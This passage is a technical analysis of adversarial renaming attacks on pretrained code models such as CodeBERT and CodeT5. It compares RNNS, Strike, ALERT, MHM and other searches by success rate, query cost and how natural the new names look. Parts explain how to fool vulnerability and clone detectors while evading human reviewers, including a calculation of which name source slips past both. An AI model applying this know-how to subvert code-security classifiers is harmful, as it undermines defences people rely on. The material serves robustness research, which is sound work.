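The smoothing rate α is 0.2. Before the first round, the current and previous names are both the original name and m is zero, so the seed is simply the original name's embedding. RNNS thus begins with a plain neighbour search. (The preprint describes a different start, in which the first batch is a random selection from the pool.)

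Each round then has three steps:

1. RNNS selects the 60 eligible names whose embeddings are most similar to the seed.
2. It puts each name into the program in turn and queries the victim model. If the label changes, the attack succeeds and stops.
3. Whenever a name gives the true label its lowest probability so far, that name becomes the current one.

After six rounds without a success, the attack keeps the current name and moves to the next variable in the order set by the variance score described earlier. Zhang and colleagues chose the six-round limit and the smoothing rate after small trials. According to the preprint, they tuned the settings on Devign, one of the datasets they also use for evaluation.

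### Two rounds in two dimensions

Real name embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the original name is at (0.2, 0.8). The first round tries the 60 eligible names closest to it, and the best of them is at (0.4, 0.7). The next seed is then:

Δ = (0.4, 0.7) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.2, −0.1)

m = 0.8 · (0, 0) + 0.2 · (0.2, −0.1) = (0.04, −0.02)

seed = (0.4, 0.7) + (0.04, −0.02) = (0.44, 0.68)

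The second round tries the 60 eligible names closest to (0.44, 0.68). The best is at (0.5, 0.6), which gives

Δ = (0.5, 0.6) − (0.4, 0.7) = (0.1, −0.1)

m = 0.8 · (0.04, −0.02) + 0.2 · (0.1, −0.1) = (0.052, −0.036)

seed = (0.5, 0.6) + (0.052, −0.036) = (0.552, 0.564)

The third round starts from there.

Most of the seed's movement comes from centring the search on the better name. After the first round, the seed has moved by (0.24, −0.12), and five-sixths of that comes from the new name's position. The extra push, m, grows slowly if the search keeps moving in the same direction. It is 20% of a move after one round, 36% after two equal moves, and 67% after five, the most it can reach before the sixth and last round.

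In this example, the similarity limit soon restricts the search. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the original name is 0.10 for the name at (0.5, 0.6) and 0.14 for the new seed. Another move of (0.1, −0.1) would reach (0.6, 0.5), where the distance is 0.19 and a name wouldn't be eligible.

The published description is ambiguous about Δ. In the text, the previous name is the best one from the previous round, but in the pseudocode it changes each time a candidate sets a new low, even within a round. Suppose a name at (0.45, 0.75) set a new low in the first round before the name at (0.4, 0.7) improved on it. Under the pseudocode, Δ would be (−0.05, −0.05) and the seed would be (0.39, 0.69). The horizontal part of the push would point back towards the original name, although the search as a whole had moved away from it.

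### The most queries one variable can take

RNNS uses 16 queries to rank a variable and at most 6 × 60 = 360 to try new names for it, so at most 376 queries per variable. A failed attack on a program with five variables could therefore take 1,880 queries, not counting the one on the original program, compared with 162 in the earlier greedy example.

RNNS's long search makes its ranking more likely to save queries overall than it would be with lists of 30 names. Ranking five variables takes 80 queries. If a useless variable takes 360 queries and the ranking lets the attack skip two such variables per success, the ranking saves queries overall when the success rate is above 80 / (2 × 360), or about 11%.

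The 360 queries can test fewer than 360 different names, because seeds from successive rounds are often close together and their lists overlap. In the worst case, none of the first 60 names for a variable sets a new low. The current name, the previous name and m then stay the same, so the seed does too. The pseudocode tries the same 60 names five more times, which uses 300 queries and reveals nothing new.

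An attacker can avoid this by storing the results or by leaving the variable after an unproductive round, as the preprint describes. A useless variable then takes only 60 queries, so ranking saves fewer queries and the break-even success rate rises to 80 / (2 × 60), or about 67%.

The first variable is an exception because the pseudocode sets the initial lowest probability to 1.0 instead of the original program's probability. Almost any name gives a probability below 1.0, so if none of the names improves on the original, the attack keeps one that makes the model more confident in the right answer. Starting from the original program's probability would avoid this.

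### Whether a good direction stays good

Centring the search on a better name assumes only that its neighbours are worth trying, whereas adding m assumes that a direction that has lowered the model's confidence will keep lowering it. Zhang and colleagues justify this in the preprint by noting that a trained model links its inputs to its outputs, so changes in the embedding space should correspond to changes in the predicted probabilities.

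That correspondence may not hold along a straight line between names. RNNS measures directions in the name encoder's space, but the victim model has its own embeddings, which fine-tuning has adapted to another task. Replacing `len` with `limit` also changes the meaning, spelling and length all at once, and perhaps only one of these changes lowered the victim model's confidence. Or the victim model may have learned a chance association with `limit` that doesn't extend to similar names.

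An experimenter could test the assumption that direction matters by taking the best name from a round and comparing names farther along the same direction with names equally close to it in other directions. If the assumption holds, the first group should lower the true label's probability more on average. The distances should match because names closer to a successful name may do better whatever their direction.

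A second test would run the whole attack with different seeds but the same pool, limits, ranking and query budget. The preprint defines two variants that would serve as comparisons, RNNS-Raw, which leaves out m, and RNNS-Direct, which adds the whole of the latest move. These correspond to smoothing rates of 0 and 1. With the names found in the worked example, the seeds would be:

| Search rule | Seed for round 2 | Seed for round 3 |
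|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, taking the next 60 names each time | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Centre on the current name (RNNS-Raw) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Add the smoothed move (RNNS) | (0.44, 0.68) | (0.552, 0.564) |
| Add the whole latest move (RNNS-Direct) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.5) |

In a real run, the second-round results would differ between the rules. Comparing the fixed list with RNNS-Raw would show whether moving the centre helps, and comparing RNNS-Raw with RNNS would show whether using the direction helps further.

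The ablation in the published paper removes only the limits on similarity and length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed update. The closest comparison is with particle swarm optimisation, a general search method that moves many trial solutions at once. Using the same pool of names, RNNS succeeded more often on all three tasks and needed a seventh to a quarter as many queries. But the two methods differ in almost everything except the pool, so the result supports RNNS's search as a whole and doesn't show that the seed update is responsible.

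The benchmark by Wen and colleagues includes an algorithm called RNNS, but it doesn't settle the matter either. They describe the algorithm as greedy search with RNNS's variable ranking, applied to the same fixed lists of names as the other searches, and don't mention a moving seed. With token-based names, its published average query count is 26,303, compared with 24,916 for ordinary greedy search (as explained earlier, these are probably totals per 100 programs). The counts are about as close as one would expect if both searches went through the same lists.

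The seed update can matter only if enough names are eligible. If no more than 60 names meet the limits for a variable, every round tries the same names, and the seed affects only their order. If between 61 and 360 do, a fixed list can cover them all within RNNS's query ceiling, so a moving search can at most find the best name sooner. If more than 360 do, the moving search could reach names that a fixed list of 360 would miss. An experimenter could count the eligible names for each variable without querying the victim model.

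Zhang and colleagues also list the lack of backtracking as a limitation. When a direction stops lowering the probability, RNNS doesn't return to an earlier name and try a different one. They expect that backtracking could raise the success rate but might use more queries.

### Strike's lists from unrelated programs

Strike fixes its candidate lists before it starts renaming identifiers. For each program under attack, it does the following:

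1. It samples 256 programs from a public collection of code.
2. It measures how similar each one is to the input program and keeps the 32 least similar.
3. It puts all the identifiers from those 32 programs into one pool.
4. For each identifier in the input, it selects the 30 names in the pool with the most similar FastText vectors.

The word-embedding method FastText builds a word's vector partly from short sequences of its letters, so names with similar spellings usually get similar vectors even if one of them is rare. The renaming stage covers functions as well as variables.

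To compare two programs in step 2, Strike uses a pretrained model's final vectors, h, and averages the cosine similarity over L token positions, up to a maximum of 512:

S(d) = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_t(input), h_t(d)), summed over t = 1 … L

Here d is the sampled program. The formula compares tokens position by position, so an extra statement at the start of one program would misalign the tokens after it. Strike also pads or truncates programs to the same length. A low score may therefore sometimes reflect differences in layout or length more than differences in what the programs do.

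Strike first selects programs that are dissimilar to the input, then looks in them for names similar to the original. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* explains that the dissimilar programs are meant to strengthen the attack. The similar names are meant to keep the result readable. Dissimilar programs could plausibly strengthen the attack if their names steer the classifier towards another label. But in a task with two classes, a dissimilar program can easily have the same label as the input, and Strike doesn't use labels to choose programs.

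The paper's tests of pool size don't show whether the least similar programs are the best source of candidate names. Using CodeBERT and clone detection, the researchers sampled from 64 to 1,024 programs and always kept one-eighth of them (8 to 128), so only the size of the pool changed. The success rate levelled off around the default of 256 sampled and 32 kept. Comparing the 32 least similar programs with 32 chosen at random, or with the 32 most similar, would test whether choosing the least similar helps.

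Strike's pool is probably much smaller than RNNS's. If each of the 32 programs contributed 12 names that no other program used, the pool would have 384 names, and the list of 30 would include about one in 13 of them. Strike sets no minimum similarity and no limit on length, so it can fill the list even when the pool contains few close matches. For `count`, the list might begin with `counter` and `cnt`, but for an unusual name like `extradata_size`, it could soon reach unrelated names. RNNS would reject many of these, although some of them might change the label.

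Like RNNS, Strike takes its names from the benchmark's own data. Its public collection is everything outside the test set, including the victim's training examples. This fits the paper's assumption that the attacker has no private training data, because the benchmarks are public, but a company's training data might not be.

Random sampling lets Strike easily try different names without moving the search. If an attack fails, the attacker can sample another 256 programs and build new lists. Each new attempt takes more queries, and it chooses names without using information about which ones lowered the model's confidence before.

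## How the source of names changes success, cost and naturalness

The choice of candidate names usually changes an attack's success rate more than the order of variables does. In the best-controlled comparison, switching to a different source of names raised the average success rate of greedy search by 5.8 points, while a fixed ranking adds about one point at most. Success rates differ much more between whole attacks such as RNNS and ALERT, but these also search differently and try different numbers of names.

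### RNNS against ALERT and MHM

Zhang and colleagues ran all three attacks on 18 victim models, made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of six datasets. Four of the datasets were described earlier. The other two, Python800 and C1000, are problem-classification tasks like Java250 but in Python and C. The table gives selected results, with the average number of queries in brackets.

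| Task and victim | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 10.40% (1,467) | 9.58% (491) | 41.28% (1,122) |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 29.20% (2,360) | 38.79% (1,069) | 39.61% (896) |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 52.29% (1,080) | 50.51% (862) | 69.18% (588) |
| Authorship attribution, CodeBERT | 34.98% (683) | 64.70% (775) | 73.39% (1,030) |
| Java250, CodeBERT | 50.50% (959) | 74.03% (962) | 75.12% (816) |
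| Python800, CodeT5 | 52.84% (777) | 36.95% (1,127) | 69.07% (662) |
| Average of all 18 victims | 49.8% (1,021) | 52.7% (790) | 68.2% (734) |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victims. Its lead over the better of MHM and ALERT ranged from 0.8 points (clone detection with CodeT5) to 30.9 points (clone detection with GraphCodeBERT). RNNS used the fewest queries on eight victims, MHM on six and ALERT on four.

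The MHM query counts probably cover only successful attacks, although the paper defines the count as an average over input programs. MHM's usual limit is 3,000 queries per program, and it failed on 90% of the clone-detection programs with GraphCodeBERT. Its average over all programs should therefore be around 2,700, but the published figure is 491. A lower limit on rounds wouldn't explain this, because MHM averaged 1,108 queries on another victim model, more than such a limit would allow.

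If the other two columns also leave out failures, they are not quite comparable with each other. RNNS took more queries than ALERT on authorship attribution with CodeBERT, but it also fooled the model on twice as many programs, and the extra ones were probably harder. But the counts would then also exclude the queries RNNS makes in failed attacks, which can reach 376 per variable.

Real names alone don't explain RNNS's success. The particle swarm attack mentioned earlier used the same pool of names, and Zhang and colleagues also gave the pool to a method based on locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar inputs into shared buckets to save queries. These are the success rates against CodeBERT:

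| Attack | Names | Vulnerability detection | Authorship attribution | Java250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNS | Real code | 69.18% | 73.39% | 75.12% |
| Particle swarm | Real code | 63.63% | 52.29% | 47.30% |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Real code | 26.62% | 19.26% | 31.58% |
| ALERT | Masked language model | 52.29% | 34.98% | 50.50% |

Particle swarm optimisation beat ALERT on two of the three tasks but needed about 4,000 to 5,000 queries per program. The hashing method used only 322 to 459 queries and did worse than ALERT on all three tasks. A large pool of names evidently helps an attack only if the attack can find the useful names in it.

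### What the limits on new names cost

Zhang and colleagues also ran RNNS without its limits on similarity and length. The ranking, the pool and the search stayed the same, so this test comes closer to isolating the effect of the names. The success rate rose on every victim:

| Dataset | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% → 72.29% | 81.63% → 87.77% | 89.45% → 91.64% |
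| Clone detection | 46.50% → 50.66% | 41.28% → 48.16% | 39.61% → 41.38% |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% → 91.74% | 80.39% → 91.17% | 71.79% → 88.88% |
| Java250 | 75.12% → 79.70% | 72.30% → 81.94% | 63.80% → 75.52% |
| Python800 | 77.88% → 83.90% | 71.42% → 79.00% | 69.07% → 72.69% |
| C1000 | 72.96% → 74.70% | 72.23% → 76.82% | 59.00% → 61.96% |

The average gain is 6.8 points. The largest is 18.35 points, or 20 of the 109 programs, on authorship attribution with CodeBERT. (The paper's text gives the maximum gain as 8.35 points, presumably a misprint.) The number of queries also fell on 14 of the 18 victims, including from 1,030 to 448 on authorship attribution with CodeBERT. Removing the limits therefore benefits an attacker who doesn't care how the names look.

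Removing the limits may help the attack most on authorship attribution, because naming habits help to identify a programmer. Without the limits, the attack can use names typical of another programmer, not just names that resemble the author's own.

Removing the limits on meaning and length together leaves the cause of the gains unclear. Names with unrelated meanings may cause wrong predictions, or long names may do so by filling more positions in the input. More names also become eligible, so RNNS is less likely to retry the same ones in later rounds. Restoring one limit at a time would separate the effects of meaning and length.

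### The same names with different searches

In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, greedy search and RNNS choose from the same lists, with almost identical results. With token-based names, greedy search succeeded on 45.14% of programs and RNNS on 45.76%. The rates were 45.68% and 45.62% with random strings, and 50.98% and 51.70% with code-based names. The 0.6-point gap with token-based names comes from clone detection, where greedy search's run against CodeT5 was probably incomplete.

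RNNS led ALERT by 18 points on average in its own paper. The benchmark doesn't establish that the names explain the whole lead, because its version of RNNS seems to lack the moving seed. The near-tie shows that the ranking contributes almost nothing, so the lead must come from the names, the moving search, the number of names tried, or some combination of these.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the names from the effect of the search method by running the full RNNS search on ALERT's candidate names, and greedy search on a fixed list of 360 real names from RNNS's pool. If greedy search with those names did nearly as well as RNNS, then RNNS's moving search would matter little.

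### The same search with different names

The benchmark shows the effect of the names themselves more clearly, because Wen and colleagues also varied the source of names while keeping greedy search and its ranking unchanged. The table shows averages across the three victim models, with queries per program in brackets (the published counts divided by 100, as before).

| Task | Random strings | Token-based names | Code-based names |
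|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.61% (59) | 52.07% (389) | 62.83% (501) |
| Clone detection | 3.72% (73) | 15.16% (250) | 11.77% (353) |
| Problem classification | 58.98% (59) | 52.15% (207) | 63.19% (342) |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.41% (53) | 61.19% (151) | 66.14% (178) |
| Average | 45.68% (61) | 45.14% (249) | 50.98% (344) |

Code-based names did best on average, but random strings matched token-based names with a quarter of the queries. Random strings also did best on vulnerability detection. If a model has learned to rely on certain names, replacing them with meaningless ones can apparently cause errors, even if the new names aren't associated with another label.

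Code-based names also had the advantage of longer lists, with up to 90 names per variable compared with 30 for token-based names. In practice, the code-based lists were probably much less than three times as long. Most attacks on clone detection fail, and a failed attack tries every name, so lists three times as long should have taken nearly three times as many queries. The code-based lists took only 1.4 times as many queries as the token-based ones on clone detection, and at most 1.7 times as many on any task.

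Some code-based lists must therefore have had fewer than 90 usable names, or some token-based lists had more than 30. Either way, the difference in length is smaller than the settings suggest. This difference could still explain part of the 5.8-point advantage, and cutting both lists to the same length would show how much.

By the same reasoning, the random lists were probably very short. On clone detection, the attack took 73 queries with random strings and 250 with token-based names, so if the token-based lists had 30 names each, the random ones had about nine. The attack might have succeeded more often with longer lists of random strings.

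The best source also depends on the search. MHM succeeded on 45.6% of programs with random strings, 38.0% with token-based names and 37.2% with code-based names. It did as well as greedy search with random strings, but was almost 14 points behind with code-based names. A likely reason is that a random string often causes a large change by itself, while milder names have to be combined, and a search that picks variables and names at random is bad at finding combinations.

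Wen and colleagues cite a gap of 42.9 points as the largest effect of changing the names. On authorship attribution, CodeAttack succeeded on 60.03% of programs with code-based names and 17.11% with random strings. But CodeAttack rejects changes that reduce the program's similarity too much, so it may have rejected many of the random strings before they could change the model's prediction. A fairer example is ALERT's two-stage search on problem classification with CodeBERT, where changing the source of names raised the success rate from 60.47% to 70.21%.

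### Why clone detection is different

Code-based names did worse than token-based ones only on clone detection, where random strings almost never worked. The incomplete CodeT5 runs don't explain this, because the order was the same with RNNS's ranking, whose CodeT5 runs seem to be complete. With that ranking, the success rates on clone detection were 17.39% for token-based names, 13.06% for code-based names and 4.36% for random strings.

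Wen and colleagues suggest that clone detectors rely more on the characters in the code, and less on its meaning, than models for other tasks do. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that renaming variables to random strings changes the characters most but succeeds least.

Clone detectors are not generally resistant to arbitrary names. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, MHM succeeded on 47.13% of clone-detection programs with CodeBERT. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, however, MHM with random strings had a success rate of only 3.73% on the same task, averaged over three victim models.

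"Random" probably means different things in the two experiments. MHM normally picks existing names at random from a fixed vocabulary, which can be as long and specific as `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The benchmark's random names are strings of letters such as `IXSfZ`. RNNS, which also uses existing names, succeeded against CodeBERT on 46.50% of clone-detection programs. Clone detectors may therefore be vulnerable to real names that don't fit the code but not to meaningless ones.

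A possible reason is that about half of the method pairs the classifier compares are not clones. To flip the label of such a pair, the attacker has to make the two methods look more alike. A meaningless string is unlikely to do that, but a real name might suggest that both methods do the same job. If so, random strings should fail mainly on non-clones, and separate success rates for clones and non-clones would test this.

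### MHM with borrowed names and with its own

MHM provides another test of the source, because two papers ran it with different names. Yang and colleagues restricted it to ALERT's candidates, and it lost to ALERT on all six of their victims. Zhang and colleagues let it use its own vocabulary, from which it draws 1,500 words at random. It then beat ALERT on 10 of 18 victims, including four of the six that both papers cover:

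| Victim | MHM, ALERT's names | ALERT, same paper | MHM, own vocabulary | ALERT, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 35.66% | 53.62% | 50.51% | 52.29% |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 55.17% | 76.95% | 75.19% | 74.29% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 20.05% | 27.79% | 39.66% | 28.67% |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 3.42% | 7.96% | 9.58% | 10.40% |
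| Authorship attribution, CodeBERT | 19.27% | 35.78% | 64.70% | 34.98% |
| Authorship attribution, GraphCodeBERT | 32.11% | 61.47% | 75.49% | 58.82% |
| Average | 27.6% | 43.9% | 52.5% | 43.2% |

ALERT used its own names in both papers, so any change in its results came from other differences between the experiments. Its average barely changed, while MHM's nearly doubled, which makes the vocabulary the most likely cause of the reversal.

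The experiments also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues' authorship classifiers were more accurate, and MHM's two largest gains are on that task. On the other four victim models, whose published accuracies are identical in the two papers, MHM gained 15 points on average. Yang and colleagues also adapted MHM to Python and Java and limited it to 100 rounds. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues used the same limit, because the query counts in the RNNS paper are strange.

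MHM's own vocabulary is also much larger than ALERT's lists, so the kind of names or their number could explain the reversal. Its names are often longer too. Across the 18 victims, they differed in length from the originals by an average of 3.4 to 6.8 characters.

With its own vocabulary, MHM lost to ALERT eight times, and six of those losses were among the nine victims tested on problem classification. Arbitrary names therefore do not work better on every task, even when an attack has many to choose from.

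### How natural programmers find the names

MHM's advantage disappears if the altered code has to look normal. In Yang and colleagues' user study, four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience judged renamed versions of 100 C functions. They saw each original function next to a version altered by ALERT, by MHM with its own vocabulary, or by MHM with ALERT's names. The changed names were highlighted, but the raters didn't know which attack had produced them. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5.

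ALERT's examples averaged 3.95, well above both averages the paper gives for the original MHM (2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results). When MHM used ALERT's names, its examples scored only slightly lower than ALERT's, so most of the difference comes from the names rather than the search.

The sample probably favours the attacks. Yang and colleagues chose functions of up to 200 tokens on which all three attacks had fooled the model and had renamed at least one variable in common. Such functions are likely to be easier targets, and an attack that succeeds quickly has less need to use its stranger candidates. The statement also combines naturalness with preservation of meaning. A programmer might find `highest` a natural name but disagree that it preserves the meaning of `lowest`.

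Wen and colleagues asked three developers, each with more than five years of experience, to judge programs from the authorship task. A program scored 0 if it contained unnatural variable names, 1 if it was difficult to judge and 2 if it looked natural. They converted the scores into what they call a detection rate, from 0% if every program looked natural to 100% if none did:

| Source of names | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
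|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97.22% | 97.22% | 100.0% |
| Token-based | 9.72% | 7.64% | 6.25% |
| Code-based | 34.72% | 20.83% | 27.78% |

A program that was difficult to judge counts as half noticed, so the percentages are not exactly the share of programs that the developers noticed. They are consistent with a sample of 72 programs per source (7.64%, for example, is 5.5 out of 72).

All three developers ranked the sources in the same order, although they disagreed considerably about code-based names. These names probably look less natural than token-based ones because a strange name that occurs only twice in a long program may hardly change the program's embedding, so it can pass the code-based filter.

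Both studies are small, with seven people taking part in total, and each covers one task in one language. Rating more programs would make these raters' averages more precise, but finding out whether other programmers agree with them would require more raters.

### Measures that don't use human raters

Zhang and colleagues didn't report human ratings for RNNS. They measured how much the names changed in length and how many variables each successful attack renamed:

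| Attack | Average change in length, by victim | Average number of variables renamed |
|---|---|---|
| RNNS | 2.0 to 2.5 characters | 3.6 |
| MHM | 3.4 to 6.8 characters | 5.4 |
| ALERT | 0.6 to 4.7 characters | 6.0 |

RNNS renames the fewest variables overall, although MHM renamed fewer on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT and CodeT5. The small changes RNNS makes to name length are less informative, because it limits each change to three characters. These changes can still be large relative to the original names. On Python800 with CodeBERT, the original names averaged 1.5 characters and their replacements 3.5.

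Length is also a poor measure of whether a name fits. Renaming `b` to `h` doesn't change the length, and `extadata` is only one character shorter than `extradata`. The figures show that RNNS avoids MHM's very long names, but a programmer might still find its choices odd.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* used four automatic measures: the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of character edits, and the similarity of the program's embeddings before and after the attack. MHM and WIR-Random, which both choose names at random, did worst on all four. ALERT did best on three, but its result on embedding similarity is partly circular because the researchers computed the embeddings with CodeBERT, and ALERT had used the pretrained model's embeddings to select its names.

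Like the programmers, GPT-4 rated ALERT's names above MHM's, but its ratings were much lower. Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original and altered programs and asked whether each name suited its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. ALERT averaged 1.94 out of 5, BeamAttack 2.33, MHM 1.16 and WIR-Random 1.18. Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the altered programs are detectable.

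GPT-4 gave ALERT 1.94, far below the programmers' 3.95, and the gap may have several causes. Mu and colleagues used Java functions for clone detection and vulnerability detection instead of short C functions, and also included code summarization. GPT-4 had to consider every identifier's role, while the programmers judged a few highlighted names. GPT-4 may also be stricter. Programmers and GPT-4 would have to answer the same question about the same programs to show which of these differences matters most.

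### Success against naturalness

The attacks that succeed most often tend to produce the least natural names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* reports this pattern across the attacks it tests and suggests that strange names work because they make the code unlike what the model was trained on. RNNS's gains when its limits are removed fit the same pattern.

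But the relationship isn't strict. In Wen and colleagues' results for authorship attribution, random strings are both the least natural source and the least successful. In the 2023 comparison, ACCENT, an attack that takes its 30 candidates per identifier from the closest names by cosine distance, succeeded on 36.40% of programs with 160 queries, while ALERT succeeded on 20.32% with 1,946. ACCENT's names were still close to the originals on the automatic measures, and on code summarization they scored better than ALERT's on three of the four measures. BeamAttack also succeeded more often than ALERT and received higher ratings from GPT-4.

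The best choice of names depends on whether a person will read the code. Wen and colleagues' authorship results allow a rough calculation, because they include both success rates and ratings. Suppose that the average detection rate is the chance that a reviewer notices a successful attack. The share of programs that get past both the model and the reviewer is then the success rate times one minus the detection rate:

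| Source of names | Fools the model | Average detection rate | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 50.6% | 98.1% | 0.9% |
| Token-based | 52.1% | 7.9% | 48.0% |
| Code-based | 62.8% | 27.8% | 45.4% |

Code-based names lead by almost 11 points when the attack only has to fool the model, but the lead disappears when a reviewer must also miss the change. With only three raters, the difference between 48.0% and 45.4% is too small to favour token-based names. Random strings don't fool a reviewer, but they remain an efficient option against an automatic checker, where they need about 59 queries per program instead of several hundred.

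## Where greedy search gets stuck and what wider search adds

Greedy search can fail on a program even when its candidate lists contain names that would flip the label. It chooses each name by its immediate effect on the model's output probability, and the best name for one variable may not combine well with the names chosen later.

Suppose a two-class model gives a program's true label a probability of 0.90. The attack can rename variable `a` to `x` or `z`, and variable `b` to `y`.

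| Names in the program | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|
| `a` and `b` (original) | 0.90 |
| `x` and `b` | 0.70 |
| `z` and `b` | 0.80 |
| `x` and `y` | 0.60 |
| `z` and `y` | 0.40 |

If greedy search starts with `a`, it keeps `x`, because 0.70 is lower than 0.80. Renaming `b` to `y` then gives 0.60, which is still above 0.5, and the attack fails because there are no variables left. A beam search of width 2 keeps both the program with `x` and the one with `z`, and tries `y` in each. The combination of `z` and `y` gives 0.40, which flips the label. The beam search takes four queries, compared with three for greedy search.

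Yang and colleagues say greedy search is liable to get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that none of the search's permitted moves can improve. In this example, it gets stuck only because it never returns to a variable. Changing `x` to `z` at the end would flip the label, so a second pass over the variables would succeed. With 5 variables and 30 names each, a second pass takes at most 150 more queries. A second pass wouldn't help in a program where two names had to change together.

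The order of variables also matters. If the attack renamed `b` first, it would compare `x` and `z` with `y` already in place, and would choose `z`. Importance scores measured on the original program can't show this, because the attack tests one variable at a time to compute them.

A beam of width 2 also works only if the useful name is one of the two best at that point. With 30 candidates for `a`, the name `z` might rank tenth and be dropped. Keeping more programs takes more queries. In the 5-variable illustration, a failed beam search of width w takes 30 queries for the first variable and 30w for each of the other four, for a total of 270 queries at width 2 and 630 at width 5.

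### ALERT's genetic fallback

When its greedy stage fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of altered programs and recombines them. The set starts with one program for each variable, in which only that variable has the new name that greedy search chose for it. Each round then creates 64 new programs in one of two ways:

- **Crossover (70% of the time):** the new program takes the names of the variables up to a random point from one existing program and the rest from another.
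- **Mutation (30% of the time):** one variable in an existing program gets a random name from its candidate list.

In each round, ALERT keeps as many programs as there are variables, choosing those that lower the true label's probability most. It runs for 10 rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is more.

In the example, the set starts with one program that contains `x` and one that contains `y`. Crossover can combine these names, but that only reproduces greedy search's result of 0.60. The name `z` can enter only by mutation. If each variable has 30 candidates and half of the set contains `y`, a mutation has at least a 1 in 120 chance of producing `z` with `y`. Ten rounds include about 192 mutations, so the attack would find the combination at least 80% of the time. It would use up to 640 queries, whereas trying every combination of names for two variables takes 960.

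Averaged over three tasks, the genetic stage raised ALERT's success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% against CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% against GraphCodeBERT. The largest gain was on authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, where the attack succeeded on 67 of 109 programs instead of 51. The smallest gain was 1.2 points, on clone detection with the same model.

With the same names, greedy search alone used 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, and the full ALERT attack used 49.62% fewer. Adding the genetic stage raised the number of queries to about 2.9 times that of greedy search alone. Each additional success took roughly 13 times as many queries as greedy search used per success.

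That is a small gain for the extra queries, although the added programs are by definition the ones on which greedy search failed. Yang and colleagues didn't give greedy search the same number of queries to use on a second pass, another variable order or longer lists. Any of these might have succeeded on some of the same programs with fewer queries.

### Seven searches on the same names

Wen and colleagues ran seven search algorithms on the same token-based names, so their benchmark is the best test of the effect of search alone. The table gives averages over three models and four tasks.

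| Search | Success rate | Queries, relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.14% | 1.0 |
| RNNS (greedy with probe-based ranking) | 45.76% | 1.1 |
| PWVS (PWWS adapted to variables) | 46.13% | 1.3 |
| Beam, width 2 | 46.10% | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 5.4 |
| Genetic | 49.28% | 6.2 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 7.1 |

Beam search gained less than one point. Its query ratio almost exactly matches the illustration, since 270 is 1.8 times 150. On authorship attribution, its success rate equalled greedy search's against all three models, so keeping the second program apparently made no difference there. This is probably because the two best names for a variable are often near-copies, like ALERT's misspellings of `bitexact`, so a beam that keeps both explores nearly the same path twice.

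Genetic search gained an average of 4.1 points over greedy search, which probably understates its advantage. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, it succeeded on 41.08% of programs, compared with 54.58% for greedy search, and used 263 queries per program. A failed genetic attack with these settings generates at least 640 programs, so the failures alone should have raised the average to about 377. The run against CodeT5 on clone detection also used too few queries, even allowing for the incomplete runs discussed earlier. Unless the search skipped many repeated programs, both runs probably stopped early. Without these two runs, genetic search leads greedy search by 6.4 points (54.6% against 48.3%) with 6.9 times as many queries.

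The gain from genetic search also depends on the source of the names. With code-based names, genetic search raised the success rate from 50.98% to 53.52% and used 4.4 times as many queries as greedy search. With random strings, it raised the rate from 45.68% to 53.22% but used about 1,290 queries per program instead of 61. Genetic search uses a similar number of queries with all three sources because its number of rounds depends on the number of variables, not on the length of the name lists.

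An attacker using token-based names and greedy search would usually do better to switch to code-based names before changing the search. That switch gains 5.8 points with 1.4 times as many queries, while moving to genetic search gains 4.1 points with 6.2 times as many.

MHM's result shows that spending more queries doesn't help by itself. It used more than any other search and succeeded least often.

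### Running two searches

Wen and colleagues also combined pairs of searches, counting a program as fooled if either search succeeded. Their best pair overall was RNNS with genetic search, using code-based names:

| Task | Greedy | Genetic | ALERT's combination | RNNS and genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 62.83% | 68.34% | 63.44% | 74.64% |
| Clone detection | 11.77% | 13.46% | 12.23% | 16.49% |
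| Problem classification | 63.19% | 63.72% | 63.19% | 70.77% |
| Vulnerability detection | 66.14% | 68.57% | 74.65% | 83.73% |
| Average | 50.98% | 53.52% | 53.38% | 61.41% |

The 8-point lead over ALERT's combination probably has little to do with RNNS. Pairing genetic search with beam search, PWVS or CodeAttack gave averages between 60.2% and 60.7%, so it hardly matters which method genetic search is paired with. In all these pairs the two searches run separately, whereas ALERT starts its genetic stage from the names that greedy search chose. Wen and colleagues didn't test plain greedy search and genetic search as a separate pair. Since greedy search and RNNS did about equally well alone, that pair would probably have come close to 61% too.

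ALERT's figures in this comparison also look too low. On problem classification, its rate matches greedy search's to the second decimal, which would happen if the genetic stage fooled no additional programs. The rates also match with token-based names on both problem classification and authorship attribution. Yet Wen and colleagues report elsewhere that ALERT reached 60.47% on problem classification with CodeBERT, compared with 49.50% for greedy search. The figures for these tasks may therefore leave out the genetic stage.

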